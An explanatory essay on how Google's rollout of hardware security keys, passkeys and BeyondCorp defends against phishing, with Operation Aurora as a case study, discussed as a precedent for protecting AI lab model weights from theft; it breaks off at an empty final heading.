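# Google's hardware security keys as a precedent for protecting AI model weights and lab credentials from social engineering

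## What is at risk when someone at an AI lab is tricked?

A hardware security key is a small device that you plug into a computer and touch to log in. It will not sign a login for a fake website, so it defends against phishing, a very common kind of deception. Google moved its employees to these keys during the 2010s, and in July 2018 a spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that the company had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a similar problem because outsiders want their model weights and many people have logins that could help an attacker reach them. Whether security keys suit these labs depends first on what an attacker can reach by tricking one of those people, and on which steps of the attack a key can affect.

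### How people lose a login

Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or pressuring a person rather than by breaking software. For example, an attacker might call an IT helpdesk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password. Phishing is social engineering by message or fake website, usually to capture a login. A phishing email might link to a copy of a familiar login page that sends whatever the victim types to the attacker. If the attacker then gains working control of the account, this is called an account takeover. *Authentication at Scale* (Grosse and Upadhyay, 2013), written by two Google security engineers, warns that an impostor can do anything the real user can do and can leave the real user with the blame.

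Because passwords leak easily, many services ask for a second factor, a further proof of identity that is normally something the user has rather than knows. A familiar example is the one-time code, a short number from a text message or phone app that the user types in after the password.

Single sign-on lets an employee log in once at the start of the day and then use email, documents, code and internal dashboards. This is convenient, and it gives the security team one login system to protect instead of one for each service. It also means that an attacker who captures that login can reach most of the lab's systems.

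The other is the session token. After a login, a website leaves a piece of data in the browser, often a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter a password at every click. In The Record's interview *Google’s Heather Adkins on infostealers, two-factor authentication and fixing the security ‘mess’*, Google's vice president of security engineering explained that such a cookie can itself serve as proof of identity, and that malicious programs known as infostealers copy it from the victim's machine. A thief with a working token needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the login has already happened.

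A company can replace all of these things by changing the password, canceling the session and issuing a new device. It can also replace the secrets its servers use. In 2014, a bug called Heartbleed let outsiders read the private memory of web servers. *Design for a Changing Landscape*, a chapter by Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues on how Google makes security changes, describes teams across the company replacing cryptographic keys that might have leaked. This took a lot of work, tracked in a central spreadsheet. But once a team had replaced a key, the old one was useless to anyone who had copied it.

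### Why nobody can take back stolen weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and the finished weights are stored in files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts on how to protect model weights from theft. It argues for concentrating on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and need only the model's architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than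 half a cent for about 750 words of text. An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. These figures are for models that are now old, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it matters more than the exact amounts.

A lab also can't supervise the use of a stolen copy. It can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts on its own servers, but not when someone runs the stolen weights on other machines.

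The loss is also permanent, because the lab cannot switch off the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A lab can train a successor, and the stolen model will lose commercial value as better ones appear, but the copy can still help someone do the same harm years later.

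The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which helps defenders because files that large are slow to move and comparatively easy to notice on the way out. RAND also points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, because they can use it through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. But a commercial model has to be available online to its customers, so a lab cannot keep the weights in a room with no network connection.

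### From a deceived employee to the weights

Suppose an attacker wants the weights and starts by targeting someone at the lab. The steps below are hypothetical and leave out all technical detail, but their order is realistic.

1. The attacker finds out who works on the lab's computing systems and sends one of them a message that seems to come from the lab's own IT staff.
2. The employee follows the link to a copy of the single sign-on page and types in a password and a one-time code.
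3. The attacker's software passes both to the real page before the code expires. The real page accepts them and issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. A login control acts here, at the login, and at no other point in the chain.
4. With that session the attacker opens the internal tools that the employee can open: chat, documentation, code, perhaps the console that manages the computing cluster.
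5. The attacker looks for a way to the storage that holds the weights. The employee's own permissions may be enough. If they are not, the tools may contain another credential that is, or the attacker may write to a colleague from the captured account, which makes the next deception much easier than the first.
6. The attacker copies the files out.

A security key breaks this chain at the login because it will not produce a usable response for the fake page. Every later step depends on that login. But the key does not limit what a logged-in account can do. The lab's permissions determine whether an engineer's account can read the weights at all and whether such a request needs a second person's approval. Its monitoring determines whether anyone would notice terabytes of data leaving its network.

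Adkins has made much the same point about Google. Its thousands of employees click on links all day, she told Naraine (2021), in *Q&A*, and she thinks security teams fixate too much on the click. She would rather ask whether malware can install itself, whether the attacker can move from that machine to others, and, if the employee has access to sensitive data, whether the attacker gets it at once or runs into more obstacles. Google aims to be able to rebuild any employee's machine within a couple of hours, so that an intruder who gets in is stuck on a computer that will soon be wiped.

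Her question about malware exposes a gap in the chain above, which assumes that the attacker needs to log in. An attacker who controls the employee's laptop can wait for the employee to log in, with or without a security key, and then use the open session. Google was attacked this way some years before it issued any security keys.

### Operation Aurora

Google disclosed the break-in on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that the company had detected the attack in mid-December, traced it to China and lost intellectual property, and that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that this had mostly failed because the intruders reached only two accounts and saw subject lines and account details, such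 as the date of creation, but no message text. The attack became known as Operation Aurora.

The post did not specify the intellectual property. In April 2010 the New York Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that it included the source code of Gaia, Google's single sign-on system. Gaia let users and employees enter a password once to use email, business applications and other services, according to The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'*, which relayed the Times report. The intruders did not appear to have taken any passwords. Three years later, current and former American officials told reporters of another loss, a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders (The Japan Times, 2013). Those orders could have shown Beijing which of its agents the Americans were watching. How much the intruders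 learned from the database remained unclear, and the officials' account of the motive is somewhat hard to reconcile with Google's.

The attackers got in through social engineering, but not by stealing a login. According to a book excerpt at Literary Hub by Nicole Perlroth, a reporter who later interviewed the Google team, several employees in the Beijing office had been chatting with colleagues and clients over an outside Microsoft messaging service. Each clicked a link sent with the message "Go Kill Yourself". The link led to a website in Taiwan, where a script exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser that had no fix yet. The script installed encrypted malware that gave the attackers a foothold inside Google's network. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* summarizes a Times report that describes one employee rather than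 several. In that account, the attackers went from the employee's computer to those of a critical group of developers at headquarters in California, and then to the repository where the developers kept their code.

The theft of Google's source code is nearly the same as the hypothetical theft of model weights, except that it did not involve a stolen login. The loss was also permanent, as it would be with weights. Google could have reset every password in the company without getting the code back. IEEE Spectrum noted that some risk would remain unless Google completely rewrote Gaia, which the magazine thought very unlikely.

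A login key would not have stopped the initial entry, because nobody in Beijing typed a password into a fake page. Requiring keys on the developers' machines could have slowed the intruders down if they used captured passwords to get there from the first machines, which is unclear from these accounts. It would also have made it harder for them to come back after the clean-up. Grosse and Upadhyay had this last benefit in mind in 2013. They left the problem of live malware on a user's machine to other projects, and aimed for a system in which a user who recovers from an attack has lost no long-term credential.

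Security keys are much more relevant to another part of Google's 2010 announcement, in which Drummond reported that outsiders had routinely accessed the Gmail accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China. Google thought the likely cause was phishing or malware on the users' own computers, and said these cases were independent of the attack on its network.

### Did Aurora lead to the keys?

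Google's own accounts do not clearly link its security keys to Aurora, the Chinese break-in at the company. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, listed results of the attack that included Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown software flaws, and BeyondCorp, a redesign of the internal network. The list did not include security keys. Before the attack, Walker said, an intruder who got past the outer defenses had wide access inside; under BeyondCorp, users are no longer trusted just because they are on the company network. Project Zero and BeyondCorp are sensible responses to a browser exploit followed by free movement between machines. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, which introduced a documentary series the same year, mentions "new hardware" among the investments after Aurora but does not specify what it was.

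The closest thing to a link between Aurora and the keys comes from Yubico, which sells them. Its customer story, *Google defends against account takeovers and reduces IT costs*, says Google suffered sophisticated attacks in 2009, found no adequate second factor on the market and turned to Yubico for help. The story does not name Aurora. It is also marketing copy, and its dates conflict with Yubico's own company history. The headline claim is that Yubico's devices have protected Google staff since 2009, but the history puts the first talks with Google's security team, which were about advanced phishing, in 2011 and the partnership in 2012.

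Some influence from Aurora is still plausible. Grosse helped run the response to Aurora and, three years later, co-wrote the paper that described Google's first experimental key. But the paper's cautionary examples are the politician Sarah Palin, the journalist Mat Honan and the wife of another journalist, James Fallows, all of whom had personal accounts broken into.

Google's engineers say they adopted security keys because one-time codes were not good enough. Google's *7 ways we're incorporating security by design into our products and services* dates the company's code-generating app, Google Authenticator, and its two-step login for business customers to 2010. Google's own staff also used codes, from a phone or a small code-generating device. When Google studied a campaign against senior government officials, it found hundreds whose passwords had been stolen, presumably by phishing. Two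 of them had switched on the codes, and Grosse and Upadhyay report that both kept their accounts. That is a small sample, and Grosse and Upadhyay also knew of two targeted attacks that had beaten the codes, one allegedly by deceiving the phone network and the other by malware on the victim's phone. They expected codes to fail in the long run against clever phishing.

Kaczorowski and colleagues explain why training would not have been enough. Google assumed that even its most sophisticated users, however well-meaning and well prepared for phishing, would eventually slip up because of a confusing screen or a simple mistake. In 2011 it began testing stronger second factors. A user who can read a one-time code off a phone can also type it into a phishing page.

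## How does a hardware security key stop phishing?

To log in with a password, a user has to reveal it. *U2F*, a set of slides by Czeskis on Google's security keys, calls a password a bearer token, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it. One-time codes have the same weakness until they expire. *U2F to passkeys* (2023), a post on Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, points out that even honest websites add to the risk, because a large site has many parts and any of them could leak what its users send. Langley contributed to the later standards while at Google.

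A security key logs a user in by signing a message with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, which the device gave it earlier. The public key can't be used to produce signatures, so a thief who copies the website's whole database of public keys can't log in with them.

Signatures alone don't stop phishing. *A Tour of WebAuthn* (Langley, 2024) starts with a toy system in which every login signs the message "let me in". A fake website could collect that signature and pass it to the real one, which would accept it. Langley then adds the requesting website's address to the message, so the real website can detect that the user was trying to log in somewhere else. A leaked signature would still work at the right website forever, so the message must also include a challenge, a large random number that the website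 generates for each login. Google's design includes both and adds a check inside the device itself.

### Registration and login

Lang, Czeskis and colleagues at Google published the design in *Security Keys* in 2016. By then it was also an open standard called Universal Second Factor (U2F), under the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium. In the version the paper describes, users still type a password before touching the device.

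Registration happens once for each account:

1. The website's server sends a random challenge to the browser.
2. The browser puts the challenge into a short record called the client data and computes its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes. It sends the hash to the security key, along with the website's origin, which is the web address that the browser is connected to.
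3. The user touches the device, which generates a new pair of keys for that origin alone. It returns the public key and a key handle, an identifier that the device will need later to find the private key. It also returns a certificate from the manufacturer and a signature that vouches for the new public key.
4. The server checks the signature and stores the public key and the handle with the user's account.

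A login runs as follows:

1. The user types a username and password. The server looks up the account and sends the browser the key handle and a new challenge.
2. The browser builds the client data again and gives the device the hash, the handle and the origin of the page that is asking.
3. The device looks up the handle. If it doesn't recognize the handle, or if the handle belongs to a different origin, it returns an error. The error is the same in both cases, so a prying website can't find out whether the user has an account elsewhere.
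4. If the origins match, the device waits for a touch, which is the user presence test. It then raises a counter and signs the result of the test, the counter and the hash.
5. The server checks the signature against the stored public key, compares the client data with what it expected, and makes sure that the counter has gone up. If everything is in order, it gives the browser a session token.

The comparison in step 3 enforces origin binding, the rule that a credential registered for one web address cannot sign for another. The browser supplies the origin from its own connection, so the page cannot substitute a different one.

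### The same attack with a code and with a key

Suppose a lab's employees log in at lab.example, and an attacker has copied the login page to 1ab.example, with the digit one in place of the letter l. An employee follows a link to the copy and doesn't notice the difference.

The attack works if the lab uses one-time codes. As in the hypothetical theft of weights, the attacker's server passes the employee's password and code to the real page before the code expires and gets a session token. The real server can't detect this because a six-digit code doesn't record where the user typed it. An earlier academic comparison of login methods had rated these codes resistant to phishing, on the assumption that relaying them in real time was hard. Lang and colleagues lowered the rating, citing a 2015 Citizen Lab report on phishing from Iran that had defeated the codes.

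If the lab uses security keys, the attack begins in the same way. The attacker's server enters the captured password on the real page. The real server replies with a fresh challenge and the employee's key handle, and the fake page passes both to the employee's browser. The browser adds the fake page's origin, 1ab.example. The security key finds that the handle belongs to lab.example and returns an error. The attacker has no signature to send to the lab, but could still use the password to get into any account that uses it and requires nothing else.

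Even if an employee cooperates and touches the key, the attack fails because the origins still don't match. According to Langley, a user who touches a U2F key that doesn't recognize the handle gets an error message. Attackers can phone an employee and ask for a code, but ImperialViolet's *Security Keys* (2018) calls it infeasible to talk someone into reading out a binary signature. Lang and colleagues designed the keys on the assumption that virtually anyone might land on a malicious website and that most people would then type in their passwords.

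Even if the device did sign, the login would fail. Czeskis's slides show that the client data contains the origin as well as the challenge, so the signature would cover the address 1ab.example. The real server would find the wrong origin and reject the login. If the attacker changed the origin to lab.example, the hash of the client data would change and the signature would no longer match, and the attacker couldn't make a valid signature without the private key.

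Langley's two accounts differ on which of these checks stops phishing. The 2018 post emphasizes the device's refusal to sign for a look-alike domain. The 2024 book says that this check gives some protection but has other purposes, and that the origin field in the signed record stops phishing. Either check would stop an attack from 1ab.example. But under the current standard, a page at files.lab.example may use a credential registered for lab.example. If an attacker planted a page there, the device would sign, and only the server could detect that the full origin was wrong. A lab therefore has to make sure that its login server compares the origins.

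### Attackers on the network

Lang and colleagues use the term "web attackers" for people who run fake websites, and they also considered three other kinds of attacker. Related-site attackers steal passwords from a poorly defended website and try them on other sites. Network attackers read or alter the traffic between a user and the real website, perhaps on a coffee shop's wifi or, for a government, at the national border. Malware attackers run software on the user's computer and can take any passwords and cookies they find there.

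Attackers who steal credentials from one website to use at another gain little against security keys. The device makes a new key pair for every account, so public keys stolen from one site are useless at another.

Network attackers are harder to stop. Websites prove their identity with certificates, as part of TLS, the encryption that protects web connections. If an attacker has a forged certificate for lab.example that the employee's browser accepts, the browser reports the origin as lab.example, and the checks on both the device and the server pass. Google addressed this with a feature called TLS Channel ID. The browser identified itself on each connection with its own private key and put the matching public key in the client data. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the user and a separate one to the server, and can't use the browser's private key on the second. The server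 could then detect that the ID on its connection differed from the one in the signed record, and close the connection.

Browsers have since dropped Channel ID. In March 2018, Harper (2018), a Google Chrome engineer, proposed removing it. Only Chrome and Google's own servers had ever used it, and it complicated the browser's network code. Three reviewers approved the proposal within two weeks.

In August, Chrome's developers also abandoned Token Binding, the intended replacement for Channel ID. Harper's *Intent to Remove* (2018) argued that Token Binding offered little extra security for its upkeep, and that it was usually justified as a defense against malware, a threat Chrome does not try to resist. An engineer at Ping Identity, which builds login systems, begged the Chrome team to reconsider and reported a lot of interest from customers. Microsoft's Edge was the only other browser with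 Token Binding at the time. Langley's 2024 list of the fields in the client data includes nothing about the TLS connection, so the defense against a forged certificate now depends on the browser rejecting it.

### What malware can do with a touch

Malware can give an attacker two kinds of access, which Lang and colleagues call session duplication and session riding. In session duplication, the attacker can use the account from any computer at any time, for example with a stolen password or cookie. In session riding, the attacker can act only while the user is active on the infected computer. Malware can copy a password but not a security key's private key, so security keys push attackers toward session riding. However, the keys protect only the login, so a session token stolen afterward still gives the attacker a duplicate session until the token expires. Langley notes that many companies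 therefore make employees log in again with their keys, perhaps every day.

The user presence test requires someone to touch the key before it signs a login, so malware can't use a plugged-in key to log in while the employee is asleep. But most security keys have no screen, so the employee can't see what a touch approves. Someone might touch the key to open their email and unknowingly approve malware's request to log in to the console that manages the lab's computing cluster.

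Origin binding doesn't protect against malware that controls the computer, because the key learns the origin from the computer and the malware can report a false one. ImperialViolet's 2018 post acknowledges that malware could request login signatures for any website, and could also exploit a touch that the user meant for something else.

Lang and colleagues concede that the key lacks a trusted display, a screen that malware on the computer can't alter. Their example is a bank transfer in which the attacker changes the amount before the user touches the key. They still count the touch as a limit on session riding, while Langley calls its benefit modest. Langley's judgment seems fairer, since the malware only has to wait for the next touch.

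Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025) advises users to check the details of each request before approving it. The browser shows these details if the device can't. This is good advice on a clean machine, but malware that controls the computer can also control what the browser shows. A lab therefore couldn't treat a touch of the key as proof that an engineer had approved a particular action, such as copying model weights.

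### Protecting the secret inside the device

A security key has very little memory, yet one person may want to use it for dozens of accounts. Google's reference version gets around this by key wrapping. The device encrypts each new private key together with its origin, and gives the result to the website as the key handle. The website stores the handle and sends it back at every login. In symbols, the handle $H$ is

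$$H = E_{\text{wrap}}\big(\text{mix}(k_{\text{priv}},\ E_{\text{app}}(\text{origin}))\big)$$

where $k_{\text{priv}}$ is the private key, "mix" interleaves the two values, and $E_{\text{wrap}}$ and $E_{\text{app}}$ stand for encryption with two secrets that only this device knows. At login, the device decrypts the handle, encrypts the origin that the browser has just supplied, and compares the result with the encrypted origin in the handle. In the attack above, this is the comparison that fails at 1ab.example.

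Manufacturers can choose their own method. Langley describes devices that put a random seed in the handle and recompute the private key from it each time. Either method supports an unlimited number of accounts, but a user can't delete a single account from the device because the device keeps no record of it. Resetting the device replaces its secret, which disables its keys for every account at once.

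A company that hands out security keys may also want to check that employees are registering those keys and not software that imitates them. It can do this through attestation, which uses the certificate sent at registration. The manufacturer installs a separate private key at the factory, and the device uses it to sign each new public key. If every device had its own factory key, websites could compare certificates and track people. Lang and colleagues therefore recommended batch attestation, in which many devices share one factory key and the certificate reveals only the make and model. FIDO's rules require a batch of at least 100,000 devices, according to Langley.

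Because devices in a batch share a factory key, someone with the right (expensive) equipment could extract it from one device and use it to make fakes pass as genuine. Lang and colleagues considered cryptographic schemes that would avoid a shared secret, but these were too slow. One published test on cheap hardware took about 16.5 seconds, and they wanted registration to take about one. The newer standards also offer enterprise attestation, which identifies an individual device. Employers have to specially order security keys with this feature, and the keys identify themselves only to approved websites. ImperialViolet's 2018 post advises public websites to ignore attestation, because it could lock out new manufacturers, but does not object to a company requiring its own staff to use particular hardware.

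The counter is meant to detect cloned devices. If two copies are in use, each counts its own signatures, so the server is likely to eventually receive a number no higher than the last one it received. This is a weak alarm, because a thief may need only one login, and the login that sets off the alarm will probably be the real user's. Langley adds that websites usually treat a mismatch as a temporary fault. When the user tries again, the counter has increased and the login works. Langley thinks the counter might be useful in the most extreme cases, with a capable security team to investigate each mismatch. A lab that expects state attackers could be one of those cases.

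### From U2F to passkeys

FIDO2 has replaced U2F. It consists of WebAuthn, through which websites communicate with the browser, and a new protocol called CTAP2, through which the computer communicates with the security key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the first version of WebAuthn in March 2019 and the third on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Google planned to remove the old U2F interface from Chrome in 2022, according to its timetable on Chrome for Developers.

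Old U2F devices still work with the new standard because the signed message has kept its layout. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) specifies a 32-byte hash of the website's domain, one byte of flags (such as the result of the user presence test), and a four-byte counter. Optional fields can follow, and the hash of the client data comes last.

WebAuthn loosened origin binding slightly. A credential now belongs to a domain rather than to one exact origin, which is why the page at files.lab.example could request a signature. A website can also publish a list of other domains that may use its credentials, so that a company with separate sites for each country or brand doesn't have to register everyone several times. Browsers that support these lists must allow at least five different names. An attacker can't add a domain to the list without controlling the website that publishes it. But an employee's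 key will sign on every domain listed, and a lab with a single login page doesn't need a list.

FIDO2 also allows login without a password. Under U2F, the password stops a stranger who finds a lost key from using it. A FIDO2 key can require a PIN or a fingerprint instead. The PIN never crosses the network, and the key can limit the number of wrong guesses. The key can also store the username with the credential, so the user doesn't have to type anything into the website. The attacker in the example above would then have no password to capture, provided that the website no longer accepts one. If it still does, a fake page can claim that the key isn't working and ask for the password.

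W3C calls this kind of credential, which the user can find without typing a username, a passkey. It may be stored on a security key, a laptop or a phone. Langley mostly reserves the word for credentials that sync between devices.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

Security keys suited companies better than the general public. According to ImperialViolet's *Passkeys* (2022), the original model required ordinary people to buy two keys and keep the spare in a fire safe, while still registering it on every website. Companies have a helpdesk that can replace a lost key. For everyone else, Apple, Google and others let the private key sync between a user's devices through a service such as iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager, so someone who loses a phone can recover their passkeys on a new one.

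A synced passkey protects against a fake login page as well as a security key does. With both, the browser supplies the site's origin, and a signature made for one address does not work at another.

Device-bound and synced passkeys differ in who else might obtain the private key. With a device-bound passkey, a thief has to take the device or extract the private key from its chip. Malware can misuse the device while it is plugged in but can't copy the private key. A synced passkey is also exposed through the sync account, which Langley acknowledges an attacker could compromise. The employee may have set up that account privately, with its own recovery process and no oversight from the employer. An attacker who can talk their way into it may never need to fake the lab's login page. Syncing also removes the signature counter, which was a weak protection, because copies on different devices can't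 keep a single count.

These are good reasons for an AI lab to require device-bound passkeys for anyone whose account could be used to reach the weights. Trail of Bits likewise recommends dedicated hardware keys for high-value uses. The drawback is that the lab has to supply spares and replace lost keys, and if the replacement process is careless, attackers could deceive whoever handles it.

A lab can reject synced passkeys when employees register. Every WebAuthn response carries a flag that shows whether the credential can be backed up to other devices. The device sets this flag when it creates the credential, and the flag must never change. Software imitating a device could set the flag falsely, so the login server should also check the attestation certificate. In W3C's workforce example, the employer avoids some of this trouble by loading a device-bound passkey onto a security key, mailing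 the key to the employee, and sending a temporary PIN by a separate route.

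## How did Google move its employees to security keys?

Google began testing options for a new second factor in 2011, started rolling out security keys to its staff in 2013, and finished in 2015, according to Kaczorowski and colleagues at Google. The keys were voluntary at first. Google made them work with the tools employees used every day, and blocked one-time codes only near the end of the rollout.

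### Choosing a device

The engineers wanted a login step that was fast and "brainless", so that it would be hard to use insecurely. It also couldn't slow down the engineers who repair Google's services during an outage. Ideally, it would need no extra hardware, and employees could easily recover from losing it.

Lang and colleagues explain why the existing options fell short. Smart cards, which hold a private key on a chip, needed a special reader or extra software on each computer. National identity cards, such as Estonia's, had the same problem, and a business might not want to depend on another country's government. Phones could run out of battery or lose their connection, and a login app on a phone is hard to protect from malware because the phone runs so much other software.

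TLS client certificates needed no extra device, because the browser proves the user's identity with a private key stored on the computer. But to create a certificate, people had to choose a cipher and a key length, which most of them didn't understand. They then had to pick the right certificate at login, and a wrong choice revealed their identity to the wrong website. Certificates were also hard to move to another computer.

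Security keys were extra hardware, so they didn't meet every requirement either. In the first pilots, though, they shortened logins and almost never failed.

### From volunteers to a requirement

Employees could collect a security key from any of Google's IT helpdesks, called TechStops, and register it themselves on an internal website. Getting the keys to offices around the world was harder, and Google needed its lawyers to deal with export and customs rules.

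To register a key, an employee first logged in with a one-time code. Google then trusted whichever key the employee presented, an approach called trust on first use. This saved a lot of work, but an attacker who had phished a password and a live code could in principle have registered their own key. A lab could avoid this risk by registering new employees' keys in person when they start.

Many employees switched by choice, because touching a key was easier than typing a code. Converting the software took longer, because many applications didn't support the keys in 2013. The team started with the applications that employees used daily, such as code review tools and dashboards, and asked outside vendors to add support to theirs. A central service generated all of Google's one-time codes, so the team could see which applications still requested them and decide which to convert next.

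In 2015, Google began reminding employees who logged in with a code to use their security key instead, and it eventually blocked those logins. A few tasks, such as setting up a phone, still needed codes, so Google built a web page that generated one only after the employee had used a security key. An attacker could still trick someone into giving away such a code, but employees now had few reasons to create one.

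KrebsOnSecurity gave a later date. It reported in 2018 that Google, which by then had more than 85,000 employees, had begun requiring keys for all of them in early 2017, and that they had used codes from Google Authenticator until then. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own accounts. Lang and colleagues report that the vast majority of the company had switched by late 2015, and they put the number of employees with keys at more than 50,000 in their 2016 paper. In December 2016, Google product manager Christiaan Brand told eWeek that the keys were already mandatory. Google (2024) also wrote that it hadn't had to worry seriously about password phishing "in nearly a decade", which fits 2015 better than 2017.

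The better date for the main rollout is 2015, although Google may have closed the last exceptions in early 2017. The choice of date affects how many years Google's claim of no account takeovers covers.

### Did the keys replace passwords?

Google replaced one-time codes with security keys, but employees kept their passwords. Google's overview of its infrastructure security describes the keys as replacing codes as the second factor. *Becoming Unphishable* (Dasher, 2017), a set of slides from Google's authentication team, shows the user entering a username and password and then pressing the key. The login times that Lang and colleagues measured also include entering the password. These sources contradict KrebsOnSecurity, which wrote that employees used the keys "in place of passwords and one-time codes", and 9to5Google, which repeated the claim.

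People may have been confused because they rarely had to type the password. KrebsOnSecurity explained that once someone had enrolled a device with a website, the site stopped asking for the password on that device.

### Login times, failures and support calls

Lang and colleagues compared login times among Google employees over an arbitrary two-day period. Those with security keys logged in markedly faster than those with codes. The researchers acknowledge that such a short sample may overrepresent people who log in often and have had the most practice. They didn't expect this to favor either method, because Google asked both groups to log in equally often. However, Google didn't assign people to the groups at random. If the sample dates from the voluntary phase, employees who switched early may have been quicker with any device.

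The size of the gain is uncertain. Compared with codes sent by text message, CyberScoop's *After study, Google gives keysticks two thumbs up* put it at nearly two-thirds, while Yubico puts it at nearly half. Neither figure applies to most Google employees, who usually got their codes from a USB device that typed them automatically.

About 3% of logins with codes failed, compared with none for security keys. A Google spokesperson cited these figures in TechTarget's *Physical security keys eliminate phishing at Google*, right after praising the keys' protection against phishing. But the figures measure how often employees failed to log in, not how often attackers succeeded. Lang and colleagues don't give the number of logins, so the true failure rate for keys could be somewhat above zero.

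The support figures cover a longer period, from July 2014 to November 2015, and codes caused more support incidents than security keys throughout. Google divided both counts by its total number of employees, so the keys' incident rate was bound to be low while few people had them. The later months are more convincing, because most employees had switched by then and codes still caused more incidents. The data have a gap because Google didn't collect incidents involving security keys while it moved to a new support system. Google's support organization estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Yubico claims a 92% drop in incidents, but Lang and colleagues give no percentage.

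The devices themselves added little delay. Two Yubico models took 192 milliseconds to sign a login and a Happlink model took 660 milliseconds; the target was well under a second. Registration took about 0.4 seconds on the Yubico models and 1.2 seconds on the Happlink.

Google bought one key per computer, or about two per employee. Each key cost about as much as the USB code device it replaced, so Google spent more on hardware overall, but it considered the time saved worth the expense. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2018 that a basic Yubico key retailed for $20. At that price, two keys each would cost $2 million for 50,000 people and $200,000 for a company of 5,000, plus shipping and engineering work.

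### What made the requirement workable

Most employees received a tiny "nano" key that stays in the computer's USB port. They only had to touch it, rather than find a larger key and plug it in. But anyone who steals the laptop also gets the key, though they would still need the password.

The change was also small for people who already used the USB code device. That device acted like a keyboard, so they had to click the right box, touch the device and then submit the form. With a security key, the web page received the response directly and could submit the form itself. Visually impaired employees could also use the keys, which was essential because the rule covered everyone.

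Google also controlled much of the software involved. It added security key support to Chrome, which took roughly 8,000 lines of code, and to its own single sign-on system. A company that depended on other firms for both would have had to wait for them to add it. That dependence is less of an obstacle now that the major browsers support WebAuthn.

Dasher's slides list both web logins and SSH as uses of the keys. SSH is a standard way for engineers to control servers remotely by typing commands. An AI lab would need keys for both, because an engineer might reach the servers that hold the model weights through SSH without opening a web page.

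### Lost keys and contractors

Employees could register several keys, so anyone who lost one could log in with another. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes self-service stations where employees who had lost or forgotten their laptops could borrow a Chromebook for up to five days. Google automatically revoked the Chromebook's access when the loan ended.

Neither they nor Kaczorowski and colleagues explain what happened when someone lost every key. TechStop staff verified people's identity before helping with some access problems, but Escobedo and colleagues don't describe how, so it isn't clear how well the checks would stop an impostor.

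Lang and colleagues mention only employees receiving security keys, but Yubico's customer story says that contractors received them too. In *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* (2024), Google confirms that its whole workforce, including third parties with access to its systems, must use a security key that Google issues and manages. It doesn't say when this rule first covered contractors. Because Google issues the keys itself, it doesn't have to rely on a contractor's own phone or sync account.

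### BeyondCorp

While Google was handing out keys, it was also carrying out BeyondCorp, a network redesign that followed Aurora and changed how employees reached internal applications. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) announced that Google was moving its corporate applications to the public internet and removing the need for an internal network that trusts whoever is on it. Google would instead check both the user and the device on each request. Because the two programs overlapped, it is hard to credit the keys alone for what happened afterward.

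A follow-up paper, also titled *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), describes the device checks. Google keeps an inventory of its computers, drawn from more than 15 sources such as security scans and ownership records. Software uses the inventory to assign each device a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk and the latest security updates. A laptop missing a critical update may be able to reach only the services that fix the problem, and Google can block a stolen laptop from everything.

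Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, explain what happens when an employee opens an internal application:

1. The browser connects to the access proxy, a gateway in front of the applications, and presents a certificate that identifies the laptop.
2. The proxy checks the employee's identity with Google's single sign-on system, where the employee logs in with a password and security key.
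3. The proxy checks the request against a central set of rules. Some apply everywhere, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices. Others apply to one application, such as a rule that lets a particular group of vendors use it.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes the login credential, so that the application can't reuse it, and passes the request on.

The proxy logs every request and also carries SSH connections. Central rules let Google react quickly. After learning of a flaw in plugins that came with Chrome, Google took 30 minutes to start redirecting every employee with an outdated browser to a page of update instructions.

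An employee doesn't have to touch the key for every request, because a session token keeps them logged in. According to Osborn and colleagues, Google required more frequent user presence tests on devices with access to more sensitive data. A lab could likewise test engineers who can reach the weights more often than everyone else.

Google introduced BeyondCorp gradually, much as it had introduced the keys. It simulated the new rules on real network traffic to find out what would break, and found services still running that it was supposed to have shut down. Applications that couldn't comply got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. In 2017, some employees still used a VPN, an encrypted connection into the old internal network. If someone went 45 days without using a service that needed it, Google warned them by email and withdrew their VPN access 30 days later.

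BeyondCorp can stop some attacks that a security key doesn't. If an attacker steals a session token and uses it on another computer, the proxy can refuse the request because that computer lacks a valid certificate. The attacker can't easily copy the certificate's private key if the laptop stores it in a secure chip. The 2024 edition of Google's infrastructure overview adds that employees must connect from expected networks and locations. But session riding would still work, because malware on an employee's own laptop sends its requests from the right device and location. BeyondCorp would let those requests through until something made it lower the laptop's trust tier.

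## How strong is the evidence that the keys stopped account takeovers?

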